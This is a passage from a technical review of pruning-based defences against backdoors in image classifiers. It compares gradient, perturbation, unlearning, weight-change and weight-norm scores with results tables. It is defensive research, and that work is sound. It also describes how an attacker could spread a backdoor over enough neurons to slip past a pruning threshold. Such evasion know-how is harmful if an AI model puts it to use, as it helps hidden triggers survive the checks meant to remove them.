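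Gradient scores also depend on where the defender takes the gradient. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues put the mask after batch normalisation in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and got a correlation of 0.92 across all layers. When they put the mask before it, the correlation was 0.30. Batch normalisation cancels a small change in a channel's scale, so the gradient with respect to a mask placed before it is close to zero even if removing the channel would do serious damage.

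These experiments used ordinary networks, so they support the Taylor score only as a measure of what a neuron contributes to the clean task.

### Five neurons, three rankings

The following numbers are invented to show how the rankings can differ. Gradient size is the average size of ∂L/∂a on clean inputs. It can be large even when a is close to zero, while the gradients of a silent neuron's incoming weights cannot. The Taylor score is the product of the first two columns. This is a simplification, because a real score averages the product over images.

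| Neuron | Mean activation | Gradient size | Taylor score | Trigger-activated change | Weight to target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A neuron's contribution to the target class is the change the trigger causes in its activation, multiplied by its weight to that class. Suppose the attack works as long as the contributions of the remaining neurons add up to at least 3. D contributes 8.0 and E contributes 3.6. Either is enough by itself, so a defender has to remove both.

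| Neurons pruned from the lowest score | Order | Neurons removed when the attack fails | Summed Taylor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | D, C, E, B, A | 3 | 0.69 |
| Taylor score | D, B, C, E, A | 4 | 0.72 |
| Gradient size | B, A, E, D, C | 4 | 1.12 |
| Oracle that knows the trigger | D, E | 2 | 0.49 |

The activation and Taylor orders differ because of B and C. B is active, but the loss barely depends on it, so the Taylor order removes it early. It removes C later because the loss is very sensitive to C, even though C is nearly inactive. For any given number of neurons removed, the Taylor order has the smallest summed increase in loss. By the time the attack fails, however, its total is slightly higher than the activation order's, because removing B does nothing to the backdoor. Ranking by gradient size is worst in this example because it removes A, the most useful neuron, before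 D or E.

A defender who will accept a summed increase in loss of 0.5 could remove D and E, but none of the three orders removes both within that limit. The obstacle is E, which the network also uses on clean inputs. The sums are approximations. If A and E were partly redundant, for instance, removing both would increase the loss by more than 1.08.

### The choice of loss

The Taylor formula can also use a loss that isn't computed on clean images, and the score then measures a neuron's contribution to something else. In *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, Li, Yu and Yi (2024) define two values for each filter, which are the exact changes in two losses when the filter is removed. The first loss is computed on clean images with correct labels, and the second on triggered images with the attacker's label. A filter is useful if removing it raises the first loss, and it helps the backdoor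 if removing it raises the second. Some filters in their backdoored ResNet-18 were hybrids that did both, like neuron E. Li, Yu and Yi warn against pruning by these values alone, because the effect of removing several filters together is not the sum of their separate effects.

An unlearning loss uses triggered images with their correct labels.

| Loss | Images | Labels | Effect of removing a neuron that serves only the backdoor |
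|---|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | Clean | Correct | Little or none |
| Backdoor loss | Triggered | Attacker's target | Rises |
| Unlearning loss | Triggered | Correct | Falls |

The backdoor and unlearning losses push the target output in opposite directions, and saturation makes their gradients very different in size. Suppose a network gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on a triggered image. The gradient with respect to the target logit (the output before conversion to a probability) is −0.01 under the backdoor loss and 0.99 under the unlearning loss. Because the attack already works so well, the backdoor loss is nearly flat and the unlearning loss is steep.

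### Gradient-based unlearning pruning

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, built a defence on the unlearning loss. The defender needs a few correctly labelled clean images and a triggered copy of each. The loss for a network f is

L = Σ CE(f(x̌ᵢ), yᵢ)

where x̌ᵢ is a triggered image, yᵢ its correct label and CE the negative log probability of that label. The score of a filter with K weights w₁ to w_K is the average size of their gradients:

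s = (|∂L/∂w₁| + … + |∂L/∂w_K|) / K

This is a gradient-size score, so it doesn't estimate the effect of setting the weights to zero. A high score is a reason to prune, the opposite of scores based on the clean loss. The procedure is:

1. Set aside some of the images for validation.
2. Compute the score of every convolutional filter from the rest.
3. Set the weights and bias of the highest-scoring filter to zero.
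4. Measure clean accuracy and the unlearning loss on the validation images.
5. Repeat from step 2 until clean accuracy falls below a chosen threshold or the unlearning loss has failed to improve for a chosen number of rounds.
6. Fine-tune the network on the clean and triggered images, all with correct labels, until the loss stops improving.

Dunnett and colleagues prune these filters instead of retraining them because they expect that a few gradient steps on limited data wouldn't be enough to undo the attack's changes to the filters' weights. They fine-tune the network in step 6 to restore clean accuracy and remove any part of the backdoor in unpruned layers.

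The experiments used 2, 10 or 100 images per class, and each test was repeated five times. The attacks poisoned 10% of the training data. Besides BadNets and Blend, they included LF, which adds a smooth low-frequency pattern, and BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels in the image. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a PreActResNet-18 network with 100 images per class, with clean accuracy in brackets. Adversarial Neuron Pruning scores neurons by perturbing them.

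| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Gradient-based pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.8% (91.8%) | 1.8% (89.6%) | 0.9% (91.5%) | 0.0% (85.0%) | 7.3% (90.9%) |
| Blend | 99.7% (93.6%) | 96.3% (92.9%) | 14.2% (92.2%) | 3.6% (86.6%) | 3.3% (88.9%) |
| LF | 99.0% (93.2%) | 75.1% (92.6%) | 32.6% (91.7%) | 0.3% (86.6%) | 1.9% (91.8%) |
| BPP | 99.9% (91.5%) | 2.4% (92.5%) | 50.5% (92.1%) | 0.2% (85.6%) | 43.6% (91.7%) |

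Adversarial Neuron Pruning weakened three of the four attacks more than gradient-based pruning did, but it lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 7 points each time. Gradient-based pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 5 points and raised it slightly on BPP. After gradient-based pruning, the network correctly classified 72% of images with the Blend trigger and 90% of those with the LF trigger, compared with 60% and 86% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

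The gradient-based method clearly failed against BPP, where results had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between runs. This backdoor can't have been especially hard to remove, because ordinary fine-tuning on clean images cut its success rate to 2.4%. With only two images per class, the gradient-based method did worse on all four attacks, leaving success rates of 13% to 48%. Results also depended on the network. On a VGG-19 with 100 images per class, BadNets still succeeded 26% of the time after the gradient-based method, compared with 0.4% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. On a traffic-sign dataset, all the defences tested had trouble with two other architectures, EfficientNet B3 and MobileNet V3 Large.

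The comparison favours the gradient-based method. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender can reconstruct the trigger, so they give the method a copy of every clean image with the attacker's actual trigger added, while the other defences in the table use only clean images. A real defender would have to synthesise the trigger, for example by searching for a small pattern that sends many images to one class, and an inaccurate reconstruction would give the wrong gradients. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to cases where the trigger can be synthesised accurately.

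The tables also give results only for the complete procedure, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the ranking. Step 6 trains the network directly to ignore the trigger, which might remove much of the backdoor no matter which filters the defender pruned.

The size of the gradient also doesn't show whether removing a neuron would help or hurt. Suppose the network is almost certain of the target class on a triggered image. A neuron with a weight of 2.0 to the target class then has an unlearning gradient of about +2.0, and a neuron with a weight of 2.0 to the correct class has a gradient of about −2.0. The gradients are the same size, although removing the first neuron helps and removing the second hurts. The signed Taylor estimate, −a · ∂L/∂a, would separate them, because it predicts that removing the first lowers the unlearning loss and removing the second raises it. Saturation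 makes the predicted amounts unreliable, but the defender would still know which neuron pushes towards the attacker's answer.

The same group has since moved away from one-off gradient scores. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to learn a pruning mask and synthesise a separate perturbation for each clean image to stand in for the unknown trigger. The mask's inverse removes neurons needed for the clean task and keeps those suspected of serving the backdoor. If a perturbation still changes the prediction under the inverse mask, it probably relies on the backdoor neurons, and the method adjusts the mask to block it. The defender no longer needs the attacker's trigger, but the optimisation is much more complicated.

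## Can disturbing the network expose neurons that clean data leave silent?

Mean activation and Taylor scores are both zero for any neuron that is silent on clean images, so neither can distinguish a useless neuron from one that is central to a backdoor. Several defences therefore change the network first, either by shifting its weights slightly or by training it to misclassify clean images. They then measure how each neuron affects the loss on the same clean images, or how far its weights moved. Most of them learn a pruning mask by gradient descent instead of computing a score once from a formula, and none requires knowing the trigger.

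### Perturbing neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, give each neuron two small numbers, δ for its weights and ξ for its bias. The perturbed neuron outputs

a = φ((1 + δ)w·x + (1 + ξ)b)

Both numbers lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With the default budget of 0.4, a perturbation can strengthen or weaken a neuron's weights by up to 40% and independently do the same to its bias.

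This is enough to activate some silent neurons. Suppose that w·x is −1.5 on a clean image and b is 1. The sum is −0.5, so a ReLU neuron outputs zero. With δ = −0.4 and ξ = 0.4, the sum becomes −0.9 + 1.4 = 0.5, which activates the neuron. If w·x is −3 instead, the most favourable perturbation gives −1.8 + 1.4 = −0.4, and the neuron stays silent. But perturbations in earlier layers also change x, so they may activate a neuron that its own perturbation cannot.

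The defender chooses the perturbations of all neurons together so that the loss on clean images becomes as large as possible:

max L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), with every δ and ξ between −ε and ε

The symbol ⊙ means that each neuron's weights or bias are multiplied by that neuron's own number. The method is called adversarial because it borrows from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a wrong classification. This method instead alters the network and uses clean images.

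### Why perturbed networks drift towards the target class

Wu and Wang perturbed three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. At the same perturbation budget, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of these images as the target class, although no image carried a trigger. The clean network tended to misclassify images as a different class.

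The likely reason is that a backdoor makes the loss easier to raise. Training on poisoned data produces neurons that can push almost any image into the target class, whatever else the image contains. Activating them causes errors on images from all nine other classes. A clean network has no such neurons, so the same budget does less damage.

The perturbed BadNets network might have put more images in the target class simply because that class was larger. The BadNets attack relabels images, which left the target class with 7,250 training images and each other class with 4,750. To check this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data with correct labels. Under perturbation, its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it put far fewer images in the large class than the BadNets network did. Perturbation also shifted the predictions of a network with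 a SIG backdoor towards its target class, although the SIG attack leaves class sizes unchanged.

### Learning the mask

Adversarial Neuron Pruning looks for a mask m that keeps the loss low both with and without perturbations. It minimises

α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The first term protects clean accuracy. The second lowers the mask values of neurons that do a lot of damage when perturbed. The trade-off coefficient α is 0.2 by default, so the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the ordinary one. The procedure is:

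1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images and draw random perturbations within the budget.
3. Move the perturbations one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip them to the budget.
4. Move the mask one step in the direction that lowers the combined loss, and clip its values to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, by default 2,000 times.
6. Prune every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, by default 0.2, and leave the others unchanged.

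The random start in step 2 helps with silent neurons. If a ReLU neuron is silent on the whole batch, the gradients for its δ and ξ are zero, so step 3 would not change them. A random perturbation can make the neuron active before step 3.

Batch normalisation cancels changes in a channel's scale, so Wu and Wang instead perturb the learned scale and bias applied after normalisation, and they move the mask there too.

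### What 500 clean images achieved

The main test used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images (1% of the training set). It covered BadNets, Blend, clean-label and SIG attacks, plus two versions of the input-aware attack. The table gives average changes across these six attacks.

| Repair | Fall in attack success rate (points) | Fall in clean accuracy (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 85.24 | 3.53 | 94 s |
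| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 94.55 | 7.04 | 94 s |
| Fine-Pruning | 76.33 | 2.00 | 1,427 s |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 96.44 | 1.47 | 242 s |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rates of five of the attacks to below 1% and that of the clean-label attack to 4%. It left the remaining weights unchanged, whereas all the other repairs in the table retrain the network. Clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points on BadNets, which was more than the average drop.

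With 50 clean images, average success rates stayed below 6% for every attack, but clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%. With 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Wu and Wang tested what the perturbations contribute by setting α to 1, which removes them from the objective. No mask value then came close to zero. Pruning the neurons with the lowest mask values still made the BadNets attack fail once more than 5% of neurons were gone, as it did with perturbations. But clean accuracy dropped sharply without perturbations and stayed fairly high with them. In this test, pruning removed the backdoor neurons with or without perturbations, but the perturbations kept useful neurons from being pruned too.

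A more thorough search for damaging perturbations doesn't always help. The next table shows the success rate of a Blend attack after repair for different numbers of gradient steps in step 3.

| Budget | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 65.2% | 13.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| ε = 0.4 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 31.3% |

At the larger budget, taking ten steps made the method prune 296 neurons instead of 233, but it removed the backdoor less effectively. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, including ones unrelated to the backdoor. Sensitivity therefore indicates a backdoor only if the perturbation is neither too weak nor too strong, and defenders don't have the trigger they would need to find that range.

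The defence worked against BadNets on ResNet-18 across a wide range of settings, with α from 0.1 to 0.6 and the budget ε from 0.2 to 0.7. On MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, the optimisation failed to converge with a budget of 0.4, so Wu and Wang halved it. Newer architectures can need much larger adjustments. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies the method to an adapter, a small trainable module inside a larger model, with a budget of 0.012 and a threshold of 0.5.

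The type of layer also matters. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. When Wu and Wang pruned only the dense layer, removing 150 of its 512 neurons, the attack success rate was still 4.4% and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. They suspect that simple triggers mostly rely on early layers.

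### Unlearning clean images, then recovering

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning disturbs the network far more. Li and colleagues first destroy its ability to classify clean images, then see which neurons get in the way of restoring it:

1. **Unlearn.** Train the network on clean images by gradient ascent, which raises the loss instead of lowering it, until accuracy falls to chance (10% on CIFAR-10).
2. **Recover.** Freeze the damaged weights and give each filter a mask value, starting at 1. Train only the mask values to lower the loss on the same images, keeping them between 0 and 1.
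3. **Prune.** Return to the original network and remove the filters whose mask values ended below a threshold.

Because all the gradients in step 1 come from clean images, the ascent mainly damages what the network uses to classify them and leaves most of the backdoor in place. The damaged network then tends to put every clean image in the target class, which reveals that class to the defender. Li and colleagues identified it correctly in every trial for all ten attacks they tried. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that reconstructs triggers, was right in 0% to 95% of trials, depending on the attack.

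Unlearning can change every weight, but recovery is deliberately limited to adjusting one mask value per filter. If recovery could also change every weight, it could reverse the unlearning and would reveal nothing about the backdoor. Li and colleagues argue that this restriction forces the network to reuse dormant backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features, and that this reuse lowers those neurons' mask values.

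A simpler explanation may be that a mask can only shrink a filter's output, so if the damaged network puts every image in the target class, shrinking the filters that push towards that class is an obvious way to lower the loss. When the mask multiplies a neuron's output a, the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask value, taken at 1, is a · ∂L/∂a. This is the product used in the Taylor score, with its sign kept. It is zero for a neuron that is silent in the original network. In the damaged network the neuron may be active, and the sign of the product then shows whether shrinking its output would lower the loss.

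Li and colleagues tested the asymmetry between the unlearning and recovery steps on a network backdoored with BadNets. When both steps could change individual weights, or both could change only whole filters, the backdoor features barely changed. Unlearning by filter and recovering by weight removed them from the deeper layers but not from the earlier ones. Only the proposed combination, unlearning by weight and recovering by filter, removed them throughout the network.

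They also left out or replaced whole steps. The table shows attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Variant | BadNets | SIG | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% (93.4%) | 90.9% (94.6%) | 100.0% (91.4%) |
| Unlearning without recovery | 0% (40.5%) | 0.4% (29.5%) | 0% (31.2%) |
| Recovery without unlearning | 100% (93.4%) | 90.6% (94.6%) | 99.9% (91.3%) |
| Training on wrong labels instead of gradient ascent | 3.6% (80.6%) | 0.7% (93.8%) | 76.1% (83.3%) |
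| Full method | 0.2% (92.2%) | 0.4% (94.6%) | 15.2% (90.2%) |

Recovery without unlearning does nothing because the intact network already classifies clean images well, so the masks have little loss to reduce. The low accuracy without recovery is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues pruned the unlearned network in that variant instead of the original. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from unlearning rather than from the choice of neurons.

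### Results against twelve attacks

Li and colleagues then compared defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. These are averages over twelve attacks:

| Repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.34% | 93.54% |
| Fine-Pruning | 56.45% | 85.75% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 14.25% | 90.64% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 5.03% | 92.18% |

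Reconstructive Neuron Pruning did better than the 2021 method against nine of the twelve attacks. Much of the difference in the averages comes from the feature collision attack. Without it, the averages would be 8.7% and 5.3%. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, the newer method reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 93.9% to 8.9%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.9%.

The newer method also pruned fewer neurons than Adversarial Neuron Pruning for every attack. It removed 41 rather than 94 for BadNets, and 92 rather than 126 for WaNet. The 41 neurons are less than 1% of the network, which suggests that a simple backdoor can depend on very few neurons. Li and colleagues found that more complex attacks tended to involve more neurons.

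These counts depend on the threshold, as further results for BadNets show:

| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons pruned | 5 | 11 | 23 | 41 | 75 | 178 |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 95.5% | 81% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 86.9% |

Li and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7, but of the values in this range that they report for BadNets, only 0.7 removed the backdoor. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.7 made the attack collapse but lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, so a defender watching clean accuracy would not have noticed the collapse. Their other rule is to prune until clean accuracy has dropped by about 2 points, which would have been enough to remove the backdoor in this case.

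The method performs much worse when the attacker poisons less data. With BadNets in 1% of the training images, clean accuracy after repair was 84.8% and the attack still succeeded 5.3% of the time. With only 250 poisoned images, clean accuracy fell to 56.3%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.3%. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did worse in both cases, with clean accuracies of 59.4% and 14.4%.

Li and colleagues report other failures. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, the method lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 65.6% after a BadNets attack. Unlearning for too many epochs can make the gradients explode and the network collapse, so they stop as soon as accuracy reaches chance. More clean data can also make the method remove useful neurons.

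### Weight changes as a score

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, keep the unlearning step but drop the recovery step. They score a neuron by how far unlearning moved its weights. If w₁ to w_K are its weights before clean unlearning and w′₁ to w′_K are its weights afterwards, the score is

s = |w′₁ − w₁| + … + |w′_K − w_K|

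The highest-scoring neurons are the suspects.

Two observations led to the method. For the first, Lin and colleagues compared clean unlearning with poison unlearning, in which they raised the loss on triggered images until the attack failed. Neurons that changed a lot in one process tended to change a lot in the other, so clean images could reveal roughly the same suspect neurons as triggered images. They illustrate this with the last convolutional layer of networks carrying four different backdoors.

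The second observation was that neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients during clean unlearning than neurons in clean networks. Lin and colleagues call such neurons more active, although the term here refers to gradients and not to outputs. They don't use this "activeness" to choose neurons. Instead, they add a penalty on the size of the gradient when they fine-tune the repaired network:

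L + λ · ‖∇L‖

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient over all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep fine-tuning from restoring the backdoor.

The full method works as follows:

1. Unlearn the clean images until accuracy falls to 10% or below.
2. Compute the scores and select the top 15% of neurons.
3. Return to the original network and, among the selected neurons' weights, set the 70% that changed most to zero.
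4. Fine-tune the network on clean images with the gradient penalty.

Step 3 removes individual weights because many suspect neurons also contribute to the clean task. For four attacks, Lin and colleagues removed just enough neurons or weights to bring the attack success rate to nearly zero. Removing whole neurons left clean accuracy at 70% to 76%, while removing selected weights left it at 81% to 83%.

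With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images and a PreActResNet-18, the full method reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 97.29% to 2.18%, while average clean accuracy rose slightly from 91.34% to 91.70%. Much of that accuracy came from fine-tuning, since clean accuracy before step 4 was only 81% to 83% in the four cases above. The penalty made a smaller difference. Those four attacks succeeded 1.7% to 7.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% to 2.6% with the penalty.

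The rise in clean accuracy is misleading because it depends on two networks that started out poorly trained. *TARE* found that BackdoorBench, which supplied the training settings, never lowers the learning rate for its WaNet and input-aware networks. This leaves them less accurate than the others, so almost any fine-tuning would improve them. The method raised accuracy by 1.1 points on a network trained the same way without a working backdoor, but lowered it by 2.6 points with a normal learning-rate schedule. Without the WaNet and input-aware results, average clean accuracy in the original test falls from 91.5% to 91.2%.

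In a separate test of the score itself, Lin and colleagues replaced mean activation with weight change in Fine-Pruning and kept the rest of the procedure. Attack success rates fell for most of the eight attacks, and clean accuracy barely changed.

The method can work with less data, but it performs less well. With 250 clean images, the average attack success rate was 2.9% and clean accuracy was 86.4%. The method was also less effective when attackers had poisoned only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor neurons' weights then change less noticeably.

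*Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, needs no clean images. The defender unlearns random noise with random labels, and the resulting weight changes again correlate with those from poison unlearning. Pruning by this score without fine-tuning tends to lower clean accuracy by more than 10 points. To recover some of that accuracy, the method matches the pruned network's neurons to similar ones in the original network and averages the two sets of weights. The success with noise suggests that the score doesn't depend on forgetting real image features. It may partly measure how strongly a neuron influences the output on any input.

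### Do backdoor neurons change most or least?

Li and colleagues disagree with Lin and colleagues about what unlearning does to backdoor neurons. Li and colleagues write that unlearning clean images alters only clean neurons, so a defender who skips recovery should remove the neurons that change least, whereas Lin and colleagues remove those that change most.

For a completely dormant ReLU neuron, Li and colleagues' view makes sense. Clean images give its weights no gradient, so they cannot change until changes elsewhere in the network activate the neuron. But in the backdoored network that Lin and colleagues examined, the neurons with the largest weight changes tended to activate strongly on both clean and triggered images. Such neurons resemble the imaginary neuron D, which serves both tasks, and they receive large gradients from clean data.

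Both accounts could therefore be right about different neurons. Lin and colleagues have stronger evidence for their ranking, because they compared the two kinds of unlearning directly and then used the ranking to remove backdoors. Li and colleagues tested the opposite ranking only in the variant without recovery, where the network was already badly damaged. But if a backdoor uses dormant neurons, a weight-change score could rank them among the safest. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning avoids choosing between the two rankings by using the recovered masks to rank neurons.

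### Retests

Both older pruning methods did much worse when Lin and colleagues tested them. The table shows average attack success rates, with clean accuracy in brackets. The averages cover eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on both Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images.

| Network and dataset | No defence | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Weight changes and fine-tuning |
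|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 97.3% (91.3%) | 36.5% (91.0%) | 29.3% (89.0%) | 2.2% (91.7%) |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 86.6% (88.1%) | 0.9% (86.1%) | 33.6% (61.6%) | 5.1% (89.8%) |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.2% (56.2%) | 40.2% (52.9%) | 0.0% (32.2%) | 1.0% (53.8%) |
| PreActResNet-18, GTSRB | 92.2% (97.9%) | 40.0% (97.9%) | 57.0% (97.8%) | 0.9% (97.4%) |

Neither of the two older methods was consistently better than the other. On CIFAR-10, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left the highest attack success rate of the three defences with one network and the lowest with the other. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed the backdoors on Tiny ImageNet but reduced the network's clean accuracy by over two fifths. Lin and colleagues gave it 0.5% of the training data, a tenth of what the other defences received, because it had failed with 5%.

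Differences in the attacks explain some of the gap with the original results. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the Blend attack's success rate to 0.5% in Wu and Wang's test but only to 84.9% in Lin and colleagues' retest. Wu and Wang blended random noise into the images and poisoned 5% or slightly less of the training data, while Lin and colleagues blended in a cartoon picture and poisoned 10%. The pruning threshold may also matter. In the retest, the method lowered clean accuracy on Blend by only half a percentage point, which suggests that it may have stopped pruning too early.

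The method can also lower clean accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. *TARE* ran it on networks trained like BadNets ones but without a working backdoor, and their clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points on average. The drop was 6.4 points under a rule that chose the threshold without using the attack success rate.

Transformers are a further problem because they lack the batch-normalised channels that these methods were built around. On a vision transformer with a WaNet backdoor, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left both the attack success rate of 81% and clean accuracy unchanged. The weight-change method cut the success rate to 1.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Against an input-aware backdoor, it cut the success rate from 92.3% to 4.4% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points. Evidence from larger or more varied tasks is limited for backdoor defences in general. In *SoK*, Abad,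 Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Newer ways to stand in for the trigger

Two methods from 2025 perturb something other than the neurons' weights. One of them, the invertible masks of Dunnett and colleagues, perturbs each clean image and uses the result in place of the trigger. It also learns a second value for each neuron, which exempts the neuron from pruning if the clean and backdoor tasks can share it. Dunnett and colleagues call earlier pruning methods inconsistent and often brittle, and acknowledge that fine-tuning has generally worked better.

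Iwahana and colleagues perturb the latent representation, the activations inside the network that later layers use to choose a class. They search for the smallest perturbation that makes the network assign any clean image to a given class, and use it to estimate the trigger-activated changes, which a defender cannot measure directly.

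## Can the weights alone reveal backdoor neurons?

Every score so far requires running inputs through the network, usually clean images and in one case random noise. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022), from the group that devised the pre-activation scores, uses only the trained network's parameters. Its method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning, is based on the fact that a small trigger can change the network's prediction on almost any image. Some neurons must therefore react strongly to a small change in the input, which requires large weights somewhere between the input and those neurons.

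### How far can a neuron's output move?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. Formally, it is the smallest L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 has a constant of 5 before its activation function. Moving its inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, a change of length 1, moves the weighted sum by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and no other change of that length moves it further. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it doesn't raise the constant.

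For a whole layer with weights W, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any list of numbers. A change in the image passes through one layer after another, and each layer stretches it by at most its own norm. For neuron k in layer l, this gives

L_k ≤ ‖w_k‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_(l−1)‖

where w_k is the neuron's own weights. The bound is usually loose, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

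The looseness doesn't affect comparisons within a layer. All neurons in a layer receive the same input, so their bounds share every factor except ‖w_k‖. If the shared product is 40 and three neurons have norms of 1, 1.2 and 3, their bounds are 40, 48 and 120. Dividing by 40 changes neither their order nor how many standard deviations each lies from the mean. Zheng and colleagues therefore drop the product and use ‖w_k‖ as the score, which can only be compared within one layer.

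Convolutional networks need two adjustments. The first is for batch normalisation, which turns a channel's output z into γ(z − μ_BN)/σ_BN + β. Because this step is also linear, the method merges it with the filter and scores (γ/σ_BN) · w. A filter with norm 2, a learned scale γ of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation σ_BN of 0.1 scores 10. Since σ_BN comes from training, the score carries some information about the training data even though the defender supplies none. For a given filter and scale, a channel whose output varied less during training gets a higher score.

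The second adjustment saves computation. Computing the exact norm of a convolution requires a huge matrix that describes the filter at every position in the image. Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights in a table, with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter, and take the spectral norm of that table. This only approximates the exact norm. For example, a 3×3 filter with one input channel scores 3 whether it has nine weights of 1 or one weight of 3 and eight zeros, but raising every pixel by 1 raises the output by 9 in the first case and by 3 in the second.

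### The threshold and its blind spot

In each layer, the method prunes every neuron whose score exceeds

mean + u · standard deviation

The multiplier u is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues use 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet.

This rule can miss backdoor neurons with very large weights if there are enough of them, because they raise the mean and standard deviation against which the method judges them. Suppose a layer has K neurons, of which K − m score c and m score c + d. The mean is c + dm/K and the standard deviation is d√(m(K − m))/K. Each outlier therefore lies

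√((K − m) / m)

standard deviations above the mean. The size of the outliers, d, has cancelled out. In a layer of 64 neurons with u = 3, six equal outliers lie 3.11 standard deviations above the mean and the method prunes them all. Seven lie only 2.85 above it, and the method prunes none.

However the scores are distributed, Cantelli's inequality limits how many neurons the method can prune. At most 1/(1 + u²) of the neurons in a layer can score u or more standard deviations above the layer's mean. That is a tenth of the layer for u = 3 and one neuron in 26 for u = 5. Pruning that many may be enough to remove a simple backdoor, which, as Reconstructive Neuron Pruning showed, can depend on very few neurons. But an attacker who controls training could try to spread a backdoor evenly over more of the layer than the method can prune.

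### Results without data

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 networks with seven backdoors each on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 98.72% to 2.81%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.67 points to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and clean accuracy by 1.04 points. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove on both datasets, with the networks still assigning 9.9% and 8.7% of triggered inputs to the target class.

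The other defences in the comparison used 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and still left higher average attack success rates, from 4.3% to 39.3%. However, some of their table entries are identical for two different methods. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning took 2.87 seconds on a CPU, while the others took 12 to 26 seconds on a GPU.

The method also worked when less of the training data was poisoned. At poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, the success rates of five attacks stayed at about 10% or below after pruning. Methods that rely on clean images often perform poorly at a 1% poisoning rate.

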